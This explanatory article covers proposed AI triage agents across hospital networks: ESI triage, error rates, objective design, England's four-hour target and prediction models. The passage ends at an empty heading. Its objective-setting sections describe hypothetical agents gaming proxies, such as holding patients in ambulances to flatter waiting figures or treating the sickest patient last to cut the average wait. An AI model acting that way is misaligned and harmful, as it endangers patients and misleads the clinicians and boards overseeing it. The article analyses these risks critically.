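# Patient triage by AI agents across hospital networks

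## Triage, hospital networks and AI agents: the basics

Patient triage by AI agents across hospital networks is a proposed way of running emergency care. An AI system would decide how urgently each patient needs care, the order in which staff see patients, and which hospital in a connected group treats them, instead of leaving triage to a nurse at each front desk. Triage, from the French word for sorting, means ranking patients by urgency when staff cannot see everyone at once. The modern practice grew out of military surgery. Dominique-Jean Larrey, a surgeon in Napoleon's army, treated the wounded according to the severity of their injuries, regardless of rank or nationality. Civilian emergency departments adopted triage in the second half of the twentieth century.

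Emergency departments need triage because demand often exceeds beds and staff. US emergency departments received more than 143 million visits in 2018, according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023). If staff took patients in order of arrival, someone with a heart attack could wait behind several people with sprained ankles. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research that links prolonged waits with higher risks of death and hospital admission. A triage nurse tries to judge each patient's acuity, meaning how urgent and severe their condition is, within a few minutes.

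### How a nurse assigns a level

Most US emergency departments rate acuity on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale that emergency physicians Richard Wuerz and David Eitel developed in the late 1990s. Level 1 patients need immediate life-saving care, while level 5 patients need no tests or procedures beyond an examination and perhaps a prescription. The nurse assigns a level by working through four decision points, A to D, in order.

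One of the handbook's worked cases shows how they fit together. A 28-year-old woman arrives with general abdominal pain, and her last menstrual period was eight weeks ago. At point A, the nurse asks whether she needs an immediate life-saving intervention, such as help with breathing or a blood transfusion. She does not, so she is not level 1. At point B, the nurse asks whether the situation is high-risk, whether the patient is newly confused, and whether she is in severe pain or distress. A yes to any of these would normally mean level 2. A nurse who already suspected an ectopic pregnancy (one growing outside the womb) could assign level 2 here, because the handbook lists that suspicion as a high-risk situation. We assume that the nurse does not yet suspect it.

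At point C, the triage level depends on how many different types of resource the patient will need before a doctor can decide whether to admit, discharge or transfer her. Several blood tests count as one resource because they are all laboratory work, but a blood test and a scan count as two. Tablets and a physical examination don't count. Needing no resources means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more mean level 3. The woman will probably need blood tests and a scan, so she is at level 3 for the moment.

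At point D, the nurse checks the vital signs. For an adult, a heart rate above 100 beats a minute, a breathing rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92% should make the nurse reconsider the patient's level. The patient in this case has a heart rate of 120, a breathing rate of 22 and a blood pressure of 92/50. The nurse moves her up to level 2, because these values could mean internal bleeding from a ruptured ectopic pregnancy. A value outside the limits does not automatically move a patient up, and the nurse still has to judge. In another of the handbook's cases, a 34-year-old with abdominal pain has a heart rate of 102 and otherwise normal signs, and she stays at level 3.

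Unlike the Australian, Canadian and Manchester scales, the ESI sets no maximum time to see a doctor, a difference that matters for automation. An ESI level describes the patient but does not determine how the queue is managed. The Emergency Nurses Association warns against the common practice of colleagues pressing the triage nurse to downgrade a patient because the department is full. A software agent would also need to assign urgency levels regardless of crowding, because levels that fell whenever beds ran short would no longer reliably describe the patients.

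### How often people get it wrong

Undertriage means giving a patient a lower urgency than their condition warrants, which delays their treatment. Overtriage means giving a higher urgency than the condition warrants, which delays treatment for others by using scarce beds and staff attention on people who could have waited. The undertriage rate is usually the number of undertriaged visits divided by the number of all triaged visits, and the overtriage rate is calculated the same way.

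The best baseline for human performance comes from Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health system with 21 emergency departments. Sax and colleagues used electronic records of 5,315,176 adult visits between 2016 and 2020 to compare the ESI level staff assigned with the care each patient later received. Staff undertriaged 3.3% of visits and overtriaged 28.9%. The study measured human triage under version 4 of the ESI and did not test an AI tool.

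The running example is an invented network of three hospitals. Hospital A is a large specialist centre, Hospital B is a community hospital and Hospital C is a rural one. Together they receive 200,000 emergency visits a year. At the Kaiser rates, their nurses would undertriage about 6,600 visits a year (about 18 a day) and overtriage about 57,800 (about 158 a day).

The undertriage figure makes human triage look better than it is, because most patients in the denominator are not critically ill. Among patients who received a critical intervention, nurses had assigned 65.9% to level 1 or 2 and about a third to level 3, 4 or 5. Some of that third had strokes that needed clot-dissolving drugs and had been waiting at level 4.

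Undertriage rates can be misleading when measured as a share of all visits. The published counts imply that critically ill patients made up roughly 3% of visits. A system that assigned level 3 to every arrival would therefore undertriage about 3% of visits under the study's definitions, no worse than the nurses, but it would miss every critically ill patient. In the example network, about 6,000 critically ill patients would arrive each year, and nurses would place about 2,000 of them at level 3 or below. Comparing an agent with human triage therefore requires the undertriage rate among critically ill patients as well as among all visits.

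Overtriage also varies in severity. In about a quarter of overtriaged visits, a patient assigned to level 2 or 3 turned out to need no resources, and most of the rest were milder misjudgements.

These rates should be applied elsewhere with caution, because the Kaiser hospitals were community hospitals, the patients were adults, and version 5 of the ESI has since replaced version 4. The measure of error also assumes a triager who knows exactly what the patient will later need. Some patients deteriorate unexpectedly after triage, so no nurse or machine could bring the measured error to zero. An average for a whole network can also hide much worse results at one hospital or for one group of patients. Undertriage rates varied threefold between hospitals. After adjustment for other factors, Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of undertriage than White patients, and patients who took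 insulin or a related class of diabetes drugs had a risk about 30% higher than those who did not.

### What joins hospitals into a network

Hospitals with the same owner can still triage patients separately. Four things make joint decisions possible. A shared electronic record lets a doctor at Hospital A read what a nurse at Hospital C wrote ten minutes ago. Live bed data show which wards have a free bed with staff to cover it, and how many admitted patients are boarding (staying in the emergency department because no ward bed is free). Ambulances or helicopters move patients, and their availability and travel times limit what the network can promise. A transfer centre arranges these moves. Its staff take the request, look for a hospital that will accept the patient, and book the transport.

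The ESI does not address differences in what each hospital in a network can provide. It assumes that a patient needs the same general resources in any emergency department, urban or rural, so the woman with abdominal pain should get level 2 at all three hospitals. But if Hospital C has no surgeon on call that night, her situation there is very different from her situation at Hospital A, even though her level is the same.

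### Risk score, decision support, agent

If she arrives at Hospital C, three kinds of software might be involved in her triage. The simplest is a risk score. A model takes her age, complaint and vital signs and returns a number, such as a 15% chance (an invented figure) that she will need a critical intervention within a few hours. The number appears on a screen and has no effect unless someone looks at it.

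Decision support turns such an estimate into advice. The software recommends level 2 and may show the heart rate and blood pressure that led to the recommendation, but the nurse decides the final level. A bad recommendation can still do harm, particularly if a busy nurse accepts it without thinking, but the nurse has a chance to catch the error before it affects the patient.

A triage agent pursues a stated goal by choosing and carrying out triage actions over time. It would record level 2 itself, move the woman ahead of less urgent patients, alert the doctor on duty, ask the transfer centre for a surgical bed at Hospital A, and then keep monitoring her. Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems scale AI agents* makes much the same distinction between agentic AI, which works out and executes the steps towards a defined goal, and assistive AI, which only produces outputs. The three cases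 differ in the AI's authority to act, though the underlying model may be the same in all of them.

### The agent's loop

The agent works in a loop: observe, estimate, choose, act, and observe again. An invented evening at Hospital C shows each step.

At 21:04 the agent observes the woman's vital signs, the other patients in the waiting room, the free beds at all three hospitals and the position of the ambulances. It estimates how likely she is to deteriorate and how uncertain that estimate is. It then chooses among the available actions by comparing their expected effect on its objective, the quantity its builders have set it to minimise or maximise. These actions include leaving the queue unchanged and asking a nurse to examine her more closely. At 21:05 it assigns level 2, requests an urgent ultrasound scan and asks for the bed at A. When it observes her again at 21:20, her blood pressure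 has fallen to 78/40 and she is becoming drowsy. The agent raises her to level 1, calls the resuscitation team and has to reconsider the transfer plan, because she may now need blood before she can travel.

The loop lets an agent correct its mistakes, which is not possible with a single score assigned on arrival. But unlike a single score, the agent's actions also affect what it sees next. If it had left the woman at level 3, staff might not have measured her blood pressure again for an hour, and the agent would have had no sign of its mistake until then. Its choices also affect other patients, since a patient at B cannot have the surgical bed it requests at A. Evaluators can check a risk score against old records one patient at a time, but this is not enough to evaluate an agent because the records do not show what would have happened under its decisions.

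### What hospitals were using in late 2026

By December 2026, hospitals had many products called agents, but the reported deployments were mostly administrative or advisory. Executives told Becker's Hospital Review that most agents running at scale did administrative work. At Intermountain Health, a group of 33 hospitals, an agent had triaged more than 150,000 computer faults in five months. Mass General Brigham, a large Boston-area system, had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents, and its chief information officer put governance, security and monitoring first.

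The label "AI agent" is a poor guide to what a product does. The "Clinical AI Agent" that Oracle (2026) sells to emergency departments drafts notes for a clinician to review, edit and sign. Duke Health's Scout summarises a patient's whole record in one to three minutes, and the physician makes the decision (Becker's Hospital Review, *Duke Health’s answer to EHR information overload*). A tool at ECU Health in North Carolina comes closer to network triage. It summarises charts for transfer-centre nurses and, by the health system's own count, saves them about 20 hours of reading a week (HLTH, *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments*, 2026). For bed management, Cross (2026) mentions a GE HealthCare product that predicts capacity shortages up to 72 hours ahead, in a trade-site article titled *Scale AI Launches Five On-Premises Hospital AI Agents*. None of these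 tools, as described, decides which patient goes first or where.

The closest thing to an AI agent involved in triage is one that answers phone calls. Duke Cancer Institute is adding an AI voice agent to the nurse triage line at all eight of its North Carolina sites. Hughes (2026) reported on 3 December, in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, that the share of calls going straight to a triage nurse fell by almost two-thirds during a pilot. In a blog post, *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload*, the physician Yesil (2026) writes that the software collects intake details and filters out non-clinical requests, and that the share fell from 75% to 26%.

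That is administrative work, but it can turn up clinical problems. A caller on chemotherapy may mention a slight fever while asking about an appointment, and the ESI handbook treats fever in such a patient as a level 2 emergency. Yesil makes the related point that fewer calls to nurses are not evidence of safer decisions. The line also serves cancer patients by telephone, who are very different from the mix of patients in an emergency waiting room.

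Research is ahead of practice, but most of it uses past records. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports a study in which an OpenAI model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, against 55% for physicians. The study tested diagnosis from case information, and a correct diagnosis does not determine which patient should be seen first. Souza, de Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in emergency department triage*, reviewed 19 studies and judged the evidence largely exploratory, with too little testing of models outside the places that built them. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, found that models separate higher-risk from lower-risk adults well, but that this does not show they are ready for clinical use.

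Some triage software is used with live patients as decision support. Xi (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)*, summarises an evaluation in which nurses with such a tool identified patients who needed critical care more accurately. No hospital network appears to have let an agent triage its emergency patients without clinicians, so the case for or against doing so has to draw on human triage, decision-support tools, tests of language models, simulations, and human-run transfer centres.

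## Setting the goal the agent pursues

An agent that chooses between patients needs a rule for which outcome is better, and people have to write that rule before the agent starts triaging. The evidence on these rules comes from waiting-time targets in human-run hospitals, accounts of hospitals that used triage software as decision support, and tests of language models. The patients and figures in the worked examples are invented.

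### A score with four terms

The agent can give every available plan a score and carry out the plan with the lowest one:

score = (w₁ × expected harm from waiting) + (w₂ × breaches of maximum waits) + (w₃ × transfer risk) + (w₄ × cost)

Each w is a weight, a number that fixes how much one unit of that term counts.

Expected harm from waiting is the chance that a delay causes death or lasting injury, summed over all patients in the network. A patient with a 15% chance of dying tonight adds nothing to this sum if the risk is the same whether a doctor comes now or in two hours. A patient whose risk is 2% now but doubles with every hour of waiting adds a great deal.

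The second term counts patients who wait longer than the limit for their level. The ESI sets no such limits, so the network would have to choose its own. This term backs up the first because the harm estimates will sometimes be wrong, and a patient whom the model mistakenly rates as safe should still see a doctor eventually.

Transfer risk is the chance that the journey itself harms the patient, for instance because they deteriorate in an ambulance, which has less equipment than a hospital. The first term already includes the delay on the road, so the builders must not count it again here. Cost covers expenses such as ambulance crews and overtime.

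The agent had two plans to compare for the woman with abdominal pain at Hospital C before her blood pressure fell. Calling a surgical team in to C would take three hours, with a 6% chance of serious harm from the delay, one broken waiting limit and a cost of $1,000. Sending her to Hospital A would mean a 2% chance of serious harm from the delay, a 1% chance of serious harm from the journey and a cost of $4,000. Suppose a serious harm counts 1,000 points whether it happens in a waiting room or on the road, a broken waiting limit counts 2 points, and $1,000 counts 1 point. Staying scores 60 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 63. The transfer has the lower score, 20 + 0 + 10 + 4 = 34, so the agent would send her to A.

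Those weights assign a dollar value to harm, whether or not anyone meant them to. If 1,000 points equal one serious harm and one point equals $1,000, the network is valuing a serious harm at $1 million. The agent would keep the woman at C only if the weights valued a serious harm at less than about $94,000.

### Weights and hard limits

A weighted sum allows any loss if the gain elsewhere is large enough. At the weights above, avoiding 500 breaches counts as much as avoiding one death or lasting injury. 500 breaches is a small number for a network with 200,000 visits a year, so the agent could face this trade-off in practice.

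A hard limit applies no matter how well a plan scores. The agent discards every plan that breaks the limit and compares scores only among the rest. For example, a network might decide that no patient with falling blood pressure leaves for another hospital without a doctor's agreement.

The two methods behave differently on a set of real planning options. In *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) took eleven ways of running a minor injuries unit from an earlier simulation of an emergency department. Each option has an average waiting time and a number of weekly opening hours, and no option beats another on both. They rescaled both quantities to run from 0 to 1, then gave waiting a weight of λ and opening hours a weight of 1 − λ. Just above λ = 0.658, an option with an average wait of 88.9 minutes and 56 opening hours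 a week beats one with 89.9 minutes and 48 hours. Just below it, the order reverses, so a tiny change in the weight decides whether the hospital staffs the unit for eight more hours every week.

Four of the eleven options never score best under any fixed weight λ. One of them, with a wait of 90.4 minutes and 46 opening hours, is a reasonable compromise, but it always scores slightly below some other option. A hard cap of 46 opening hours would select it. Offering managers only a choice of weights therefore hides such compromises from them.

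Hard limits leave the agent with no permitted plan when every plan violates them. This would happen under a rule that level 1 patients never wait if two of them reached Hospital C and it had one resuscitation bay. The agent needs a fallback, such as choosing the plan with the smallest violation and immediately calling a senior doctor. The agent would also sacrifice any weighted goal, however important, to avoid breaking a hard limit. An absolute rule that nobody waits more than four hours would pull a doctor away from a stroke patient to see someone with a sprained wrist who had waited three hours and 59 minutes. These are reasons to keep hard limits to a short list of things that nobody in the network would want to trade off, and to use weights for everything else.

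### Whom to put first

The weights also determine which patients get priority, and people have long argued about who deserves it. Suppose a coach crash fills Hospital A, and three patients need its last operating theatre, but only one can have it tonight.

| Patient | Chance of survival without the theatre | Chance of survival with it | Time waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5% | 10% | 1 hour |
| Q | 40% | 90% | 2 hours |
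| R | 85% | 95% | 6 hours |

Treating the sickest first, which was Larrey's rule on the battlefield, means choosing P. Basu (2026), in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, argues that sorting patients is legitimate only insofar as it tracks need. A nurse can apply the rule in minutes without judging a patient's worth or future. On an ordinary day it also saves lives, since very sick patients often gain the most from fast treatment. In a surge, however, it can save fewer lives. Giving P the operating theatre raises P's chance of survival by five percentage points, while Q, who would have gained fifty, goes without.

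The principle of greatest benefit favours Q. Its defenders say that every life counts the same, so a hospital that cannot save everyone should save as many as it can. Disaster plans tend towards this principle when they set aside a category for patients whom treatment is unlikely to save. But the principle requires predicting benefit, which is harder than judging how ill someone looks. It also tends to disadvantage people with disabilities or chronic illness, whose predicted benefit is often lower, sometimes because they had worse care in the past. Someone must also define benefit, because counting years of life instead of lives would give younger patients higher priority.

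Under equal chances, the three patients draw lots. Nobody can bias a lottery or talk their way past it, and it shows each patient the same respect. Here it would raise the chance of survival by about 22 points on average, compared with 50 for choosing Q, and that loss is hard to defend to Q's family when the doctors knew the odds. The case for a lottery is much stronger when the estimates can't show which of two patients would benefit more. If Q and a fourth patient had forecasts of 50 and 48 points, each uncertain by 15, always picking the higher number would mean basing a life-or-death choice on a difference the forecasts can't support.

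R has waited longest. Prioritising patients by waiting time is easy to explain, and it prevents a patient with a minor but painful injury from being overtaken all night. But arrival time depends on luck and on how far away people live, so after the crash this rule would favour those who happened to be near the hospital.

The scoring formula minimises total expected harm, so it already resolves this dispute by selecting Q. To make it select P, the builders would have to weight harm more heavily for the patients with the worst prospects, and P's weight would have to be more than ten times Q's. To give priority to patients who have waited longer, they would have to add a term that grows with every minute of waiting. To give patients equal chances, they would have to add a random draw among those whose scores are too close to separate.

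Most networks would probably want the agent to put the sickest patients first at normal times, with some credit for time waited, and to aim for the greatest benefit when there are more patients than the network can treat. If the agent made this change by itself as beds ran short, a patient could lose a chance of treatment without any person having decided that the emergency justified it. A named official should therefore declare the surge, and the agent should record which rule it applied to each patient. The ESI levels should stay the same.

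### What England's four-hour target did

Nobody can observe harm from waiting at the moment of decision, so builders will reach for a proxy, a measurable stand-in. Minutes are the obvious choice, and England has steered its emergency departments by them for two decades. From 2004, hospitals had to admit, transfer or discharge 98% of patients within four hours. The government lowered the figure to 95% in 2010, according to *Why are there long waits at English emergency departments?*

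The four-hour target appeared to work. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that the share of patients spending more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004, even though more people were coming. It also presents evidence of how some hospitals achieved this. Waiting times clustered just under four hours. Managers drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations during the weeks when performance was measured. Some hospitals kept patients waiting outside in ambulances until they were confident of seeing them within four hours of entry. Under a related target, patients had to have a bed within 12 hours of emergency admission, and hospitals met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. In 2004–05, official figures showed 96% of patients spending less than four hours in emergency departments, while a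 survey of patients put the share at 77%.

The targets also harmed some patients they did not cover. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and 25 people lost their vision over two years. Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the reported improvement was real, because nobody systematically audited the figures. *National targets, process transformation and local consequences in an NHS emergency department* cites a systematic review in which the target did not consistently improve clinical outcomes. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) examines how gaming of the country's six-hour target varied between four organisations.

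An agent could game a waiting-time target without intending to cheat. It compares plans by their scores, and if waiting time is measured from arrival at the hospital door, a plan that holds a patient in an ambulance scores well. An agent directing ambulances across three hospitals would have more such plans available than any single manager.

A threshold has a second weakness, even when nobody games it. A four-hour target counts a wait of five hours and one of 25 hours as the same failure. The National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026) estimates that 1.2 million patients in England waited between 12 and 24 hours in 2025 and more than 500,000 waited longer, though the figures for the longest waits come from unvalidated data. Patients who waited 12 hours or more were twice as likely to die within 30 days as those who waited two hours, but this association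 alone does not prove that the wait caused the deaths.

Pooling easy and hard cases also creates a temptation to see more minor patients, since that is the quickest way to raise the combined figure. Units for minor injuries and single specialties see about 96% of patients within four hours, compared with 60.9% in major departments. The Independent reported that Adrian Boyle, as president of the Royal College of Emergency Medicine, accused the government of concentrating on "cut fingers and sprained ankles" at the expense of older patients waiting for beds. The gap alone does not prove that a hospital is gaming its figures. At Homerton in east London, board papers linked the longest delays mainly to the flow of patients through the wards and out of the hospital, according to the Hackney Citizen's *A target that rewards the least sick*.

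Paying hospitals to improve the proxy has had modest results. In March 2026, hospitals could win a share of £80 million for good or much improved four- and 12-hour A&E waiting figures. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine's *Minor, incentive-driven improvements in A&E performance 'no cause for celebration'* (2026) reports that major departments reached 64.1% on the four-hour measure. After a similar scheme in March 2025, performance fell back the next month, even though fewer patients attended.

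### An agent told to cut the average wait

Mean waiting time would be dangerous as an agent's only goal, although a 2019 review of NHS standards proposed it as a measure for emergency departments. Its advantage is that it has no sharp cutoff at four hours.

At Hospital B, one doctor is free and six patients are waiting. Five have minor injuries that need ten minutes each, and the sixth has a suspected blood infection that needs an hour. If the doctor treats the infection first, the patients wait 0, 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 minutes, an average of 67. If the doctor treats the minor injuries first, they wait 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 minutes, an average of 25. An agent told to minimize the average wait would therefore put the sickest patient last. If another patient with a minor injury arrives every ten minutes, the agent will keep the patient with the suspected infection waiting, because treating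 each quick case first keeps the average lower.

If the agent instead minimises expected harm, it treats the patient with the infection first. Suppose every ten minutes of waiting adds 0.2 percentage points to that patient's risk of serious harm, and 0.001 points to the risk for each minor case. Treating the minor cases first adds a total of 1.01 points across all the patients. Starting with the infection adds 0.04, about 25 times less, but makes the average wait much longer. The objective determines the order of the queue, so the builders cannot fix a bad objective by making the agent better at pursuing it.

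### Cost as a stand-in for need

A goal based on cost can mislead an agent in ways that are harder to see than with a goal based on time. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care. The software predicted the cost of each patient's care and treated high cost as high need. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so the software gave Black patients lower scores and fewer of them qualified for help. Boresta and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that opaque algorithms can encode hidden biases.

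This could have happened even with accurate cost predictions. The designers had chosen the wrong thing for the software to predict, and more data of the same kind would have reproduced the error.

A triage agent could make the same mistake. Levels 3 to 5 of the ESI depend on how many types of resource a patient will need. An agent that learned this from old records would learn how many resources hospitals gave similar patients, rather than how many those patients needed. If staff had ordered too few scans for one group, the agent would rate that group as less urgent, and its decisions would then create new records with too few scans. Basu similarly worries about software that treats a patient's social identity, or her skill at describing symptoms, as a sign of medical need. Tests for biased ranking can catch some of this before launch, but only if the testers measure need by something other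 than past spending or treatment.

### Whose costs count

Even an accurate cost term depends on whose accounts it comes from. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) compares three US emergency departments before and after they introduced software that recommends a triage level to the nurse. The time a typical patient spent in the department fell by 19 minutes, or about 16 after adjustment for other changes. The departments took 7,795 more visits in the six months after the change than in the six months before, and revenue rose by $15.4 million.

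They then calculated the cost of those extra visits in two ways. From the hospital's perspective, 70% of costs are fixed, because staff and buildings have to be ready at all hours. An extra patient adds little beyond supplies and drugs, so costs rose by $2.9 million and the hospital gained $12.6 million. The method common in public policy counts every visit at the average cost, about $1,600. By that method, costs rose by $14.5 million and the hospital gained $0.9 million.

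The same gap appears in the software's value. For a full department that becomes 5% more efficient, the software breaks even at $66.02 a visit on the hospital's accounts and at $4.69 on the public-policy method. For the example network's 200,000 visits a year, the most worth spending would be $13.2 million a year on the hospital's accounts and about $940,000 on the public-policy method. At $20 a visit, the hospital's finance director would buy the software, but an official using average costs would refuse it.

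Neither figure measures the benefit to the public, since the model left out the patients' own perspective. The study's funder, Danaher, owns the company that sells the software, and two of the researchers work for a Danaher subsidiary and are entitled to royalties. The comparison does show how far interests can diverge over a single tool. Insurers, taxpayers or patients pay for the hospital's extra revenue. If Hospital B's additional patients would otherwise have gone to Hospital A, B gains but the network as a whole may gain nothing. An agent whose objective includes B's margin would still have a reason to attract those patients.

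### Asking language models for the weights

People find it hard to put numbers on trade-offs like these, and surveys of patients and staff are slow. One shortcut is to have language models play the patient, the doctor and the manager, and to use their answers as weights. Boresta and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with Qwen3.5 models small enough to run on local machines.

In one experiment, two models in the role of a patient, a physician or an operations manager chose between pairs of the minor injuries options described above. Every pair appeared twice, with the order reversed. The models chose the first option between 69% and 90% of the time, depending on the model and the role, compared with the 50% expected if order made no difference. In ten further comparisons for each role, one option was better on both waiting time and opening hours. The larger model always chose it. The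 smaller one chose the worse option in six of 30 cases, all with the worse option listed first. Waiting times and opening hours clearly helped to predict choices, beyond what order alone could predict, for only two of the six combinations of model and role.

A separate experiment on outpatient scheduling used a still smaller model. Three agents, playing an intake worker, a care provider and a scheduler, rated the importance of patients' waiting, the provider's idle time and overtime. At first, each agent gave its own role's concern more relative weight than the others did, in all 12 comparisons. After the agents saw one another's scores and revised their own over three rounds, only three of the 12 differences clearly remained, and six had reversed. When the agents also exchanged arguments, one remained. Averaging the scores necessarily kept all 12. A committee of such agents could therefore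 report a consensus that no longer reflects the different priorities it was set up to represent.

Larger models might do better, and the experiments did not compare the models' answers with those of real patients or staff. Until someone does, a network has no grounds for treating a model's answers as its patients' wishes. One part of the method is also useful for weights that people provide. Boresta and colleagues also took a range of plausible weights and looked for the option whose worst score across that range was lowest. In five of the six emergency department cases, this led to a different choice than average weights had. A network could test the agent's objective across the range of weights on which its own people disagree, and send the decisions that change back to them for discussion.

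### Who should set and sign off the weights

Setting the goal involves questions of fact and questions of value. Emergency physicians and statisticians can estimate how fast risk rises with delay and check their estimates against records. How many missed waiting limits equal one serious harm is a value judgment that cannot be settled by checking records. Software suppliers and hospital finance offices have no special standing to make that judgment, and both have money at stake in it.

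A network board could reasonably decide the second kind of question, though this arrangement is untested. The board would include patients, front-line staff and managers, with a seat for each hospital. Hospital C needs its own seat because its patients would bear most of the transfer risk. The network's chief medical officer would sign the board's decisions and be accountable for them. The public health authority needs to agree to the surge rule in advance, since that rule may determine who goes untreated. Neither the supplier nor the agent should be able to change a weight afterwards without a new signature.

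The people who check performance should be independent of those who benefit from good figures. Bevan and Hood point out that in England, much of the data came from the institutions the government was rating. The board should also sign the trade-offs within the formula, not just the formula itself, in words that a patient could dispute: one death or lasting injury counts as much as 500 breaches of a waiting limit, or $1 million.

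## Estimating how urgent each patient is

The agent's objective depends on how much harm each patient would suffer by waiting. All the models tested so far estimate this only indirectly, by predicting something easier to find in hospital records, such as whether a patient will need intensive care or a ward bed, or by trying to match the triage level a clinician would assign. Almost all the evidence comes from past records and simulated conversations. The main exception is a study at Mount Sinai in New York, where researchers compared a model's predictions with those nurses made during live triage but didn't use the model in care.

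### From the front desk to a level

An agent estimates urgency mostly from information a triage nurse already collects: the complaint, the vital signs, the patient's history and the nurse's own note. *Emergency department triage prediction of clinical outcomes using machine learning models* (Raita, Goto and colleagues, 2019) used only routine triage data, from US visits between 2007 and 2015. *Predicting hospital admission at emergency department triage using machine learning* (Hong, Haimovich and Taylor, 2018) used 972 variables from each visit, including the patient's history.

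The Mount Sinai model, which Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025) describe in *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, turns such inputs into a probability by averaging two estimates. The first is based on the patient's age, vital signs, ESI level, past diagnoses and number of earlier visits. It is the sum of many small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the error left by the trees before it. The second comes from a small language model that converts the nurse's note into a probability.

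Suppose the example network trained a model of this design to predict critical interventions instead of admissions. For the 28-year-old with abdominal pain at Hospital C, the first half might give 12%, mainly because of her pulse of 120 and low blood pressure. The second might give 18%, because the note mentions that her last period was eight weeks ago. Her estimated risk would be 15%.

The agent needs more than one cut-off to turn a 15% risk into an ESI level. Level 1 depends on what a patient needs now, so the agent can assign it to someone who has stopped breathing without predicting their risk. The predicted risk matters most for level 2, which the agent assigns to anyone whose risk exceeds a threshold. To choose between levels 3, 4 and 5, the agent needs a second model that predicts how many resources the patient will need, and this model can repeat old patterns of undertreatment even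 if the first model is sound.

### Models trained on past visits

Nover and colleagues trained their model on visits from 2019 to 2023 and tested it on 46,912 visits in September and October 2024. At the end of each triage, one of 574 nurses predicted whether the patient would be admitted. The paper reports six hospitals, while the Becker's Hospital Review article *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* reports seven.

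Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom it does not flag. Both depend on the threshold for flagging.

| Who predicted | Sensitivity | Specificity | Admissions missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, threshold 10% | 94.3% | 57.6% | 516 | 16,026 |
| Model, threshold 30% | 70.8% | 88.9% | 2,668 | 4,195 |
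| Model, threshold 50% | 45.3% | 96.7% | 4,986 | 1,230 |
| Nurses | 64.8% | 85.7% | about 3,200 | about 5,400 |

At a threshold of 30%, the model beat the nurses on both measures. Accuracy, the share of all predictions that were right, is a poor guide for choosing a threshold. It was highest at 50%, where the model missed more than half the admissions. Because most patients were not admitted, a rule that predicted no admissions would have been right about 81% of the time. Human predictions can look good for the same reason. In Armstrong (2025), *Evaluating the Accuracy of Triage Nurses in Predicting Patient Admissions*, nurses at a community hospital were right 85.8% of the time but identified only 36.6% of the patients who were later admitted.

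Admission is also a weak proxy for urgency. Someone with a severe allergic reaction needs treatment within minutes and may go home the same day, while a patient with a broken hip will need a bed but can often wait a little. In the Mount Sinai records, hospitals admitted only 38.6% of level 2 patients. Mount Sinai's researchers intended the model for planning beds, which is a better use for it.

The comparison does not show that an agent could replace the nurse, because the model used the nurse's note and ESI level. The ESI level was among its three strongest single inputs. Adding the nurses' yes-or-no predictions slightly lowered accuracy, from 86.7% to 86.2%, but an agent working without a nurse would still need equally good substitutes for the note and ESI level. The researchers also dropped about 24% of the original visits because the age or text was missing, and a working agent would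 have to handle those patients too.

Hospitals with little data can get impressive but unreliable results. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments* (Lansiaux, Azzouz and colleagues, 2026) compared three models trained in Lille, the best of which matched the level chosen by senior physicians in 90% of cases. But that model scored perfectly on the visits used to train it and only about 50% on visits held back for checking, a sign that it had largely memorised its examples. The study covered just 657 of 73,236 visits, and only four of those patients were in the most urgent category, too few to estimate the rate of dangerous misses.

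### What an AUC of 0.874 means

Researchers usually summarise the performance of such models with the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who became critically ill than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms as the threshold changes.

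In their October 2026 meta-analysis, Ashour and El-Banna combined four studies of adults in emergency departments and found that AI models had a pooled AUC of 0.874 for predicting critical care or deterioration. Given one patient who had this outcome and one who did not, the models would rank the first as higher risk about 87% of the time. In each study, the AI model's AUC was 0.065 to 0.120 higher than that of conventional triage.

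The prediction interval is a better guide than the average to how the model would perform at a new hospital, where the AUC would be expected to fall between 0.803 and 0.922. At the lower end, the model would put about one pair of patients in five in the wrong order, and at the upper end about one in 13. The four pooled studies, including Raita and colleagues', date from 2018 to 2021, so the pooled figure reflects an older generation of models. Of the 14 prediction-model studies in the wider review, Ashour and El-Banna judged only one to be at low risk of bias.

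Better inputs may improve predictions. Nover and colleagues report that Hong and colleagues' AUC for predicting admission rose from 0.88 to 0.93 when they added patients' histories to the triage data.

But a network cannot work out from an AUC how many patients the agent will miss. The AUC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no hospital would use, while a triage agent uses only one. All three model rows in the Mount Sinai table come from one model with an AUC of 0.894, yet missed admissions range from 516 to 4,986 depending on the threshold. The AUC also depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk. If a fault halved every predicted risk, the AUC would stay the same while many patients fell below the threshold.

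### Where to set the threshold

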